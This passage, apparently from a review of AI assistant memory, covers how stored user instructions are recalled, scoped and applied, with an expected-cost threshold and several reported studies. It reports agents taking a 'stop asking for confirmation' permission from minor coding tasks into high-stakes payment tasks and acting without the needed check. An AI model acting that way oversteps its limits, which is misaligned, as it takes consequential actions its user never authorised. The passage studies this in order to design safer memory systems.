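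For Qwen3-8B, the average error was 1.57 without further instructions, 1.40 with a written description of the desired level, and 1.13 after training. This improvement is modest, since a model that always answered at level 3 would have an average error of 1.2 if all five levels were equally common in the test. But the trained model does respond to the setting. When people compared pairs of answers, they agreed with the intended order in 77% of cases, compared with 65% for the written description.

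Huang and colleagues warn that hiding some memories before the model answers may remove critical constraints. Their own control could have a similar effect. If the Lisbon user asked for a completely fresh approach to the planning update, a low setting should make the model rely less on earlier drafts but still obey her ban. They didn't test prohibitions separately, so a developer would be wise to apply the control only to tastes and past work.

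### Recalling too much or too little

Whether a system should err towards recalling too much or too little depends on what each mistake costs. Let $a$ be the probability that an instruction applies, $L_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of ignoring it when it does, and $L_{\text{false}}$ the cost of following it when it doesn't. Following it has the lower expected cost when

$$a > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}$$

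With invented costs, the threshold varies enormously.

| Instruction | Cost of ignoring it wrongly | Cost of following it wrongly | Follow it if its probability of applying exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't delete emails without asking me" | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| "Use metric units" | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| "Don't ask me before running commands" | 1 | 99 | 99% |

If a user has banned irreversible actions, the assistant should ask before taking one even if the ban probably doesn't apply, because answering takes the user only a few seconds. If an instruction is a matter of taste, wrongly applying it and wrongly ignoring it are both minor mistakes, so a filter that is right most of the time is good enough. A permission removes a safeguard, so the same caution favours ignoring it when it may not apply.

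Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, measured how often agents apply a permission given during minor tasks to high-stakes ones. While agents did small coding tasks, such as deleting an old to-do file, the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents saved notes about this instruction, and the software automatically loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as payments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, compared with less than 1% without memory. The researchers designed the tasks to reveal harm and tested mostly Claude models. But the notes were always in the context, as pinned text would be, so pinning permissions as well as prohibitions could make an assistant more dangerous.

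False alarms can also do more harm when they are frequent. A user who keeps getting warnings about risks she has already dealt with may stop reading them, and then she will miss the correct warnings too. This limits how far a developer can favor recall over precision, even for serious prohibitions.

A single system can also miss an instruction that applies and follow one that doesn't. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether assistants remember how users want to interact with them. In one case, an assistant had to decide whether to contact a user at work unprompted. All four memory stores contained the user's objection, but only one returned it to the assistant. In the same benchmark, assistants also applied preferences from one context to others.

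### Storing the scope with the constraint

A supporter of always-visible constraints can reply that the problem is storing an instruction without its limits. If the memory recorded when "no need to check with me" applied, the assistant could always see the instruction and still not apply it to payments.

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average on a five-level scale. *MemBubble* (2026) includes a check for this error. If a user once asks for code in ANSI C, an old standard of the C programming language, the memory shouldn't record that the user always prefers ANSI C.

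Several systems store limits explicitly. The system in *Who Remembers What?* (2026) gives every entry a lesson and a description of the situation in which it applies. It also records whether the entry is for everyone, one user, one agent, or one user working with one agent. For the Lisbon entry, the situation could be "writing anything the team might read" and the lesson "leave out the move". The situation would probably also make the entry easier to retrieve, like one of T-Mem's triggers.

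The evidence is mixed on whether storing an instruction's limits changes behaviour. Liang and colleagues gave some agents the original transcript instead of a note, so they had the full circumstances. On single-action tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. But on tasks that involved carrying out a batch of reviewed decisions, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either. All eight models tested in MemDrift also misapplied memories that the researchers put directly into the prompt, even though those memories stated their personal context.

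Writing down a limit therefore doesn't ensure that a model will respect it. Program code can enforce some limits instead, as it did in the reference system in Ding and colleagues' pilot. Code can check a list of recipients, but it can't easily determine whether finance will pass on the news.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that can learn such limits. It stores conditions for when to use or avoid a memory, and a checking model can add a condition after the system uses a memory in the wrong situation. This is a reasonable way to learn that a user wants miles for trips in the United States and kilometres elsewhere. But with the Lisbon instruction, the system would have to reveal the secret to finance before it could learn that the instruction covers finance.
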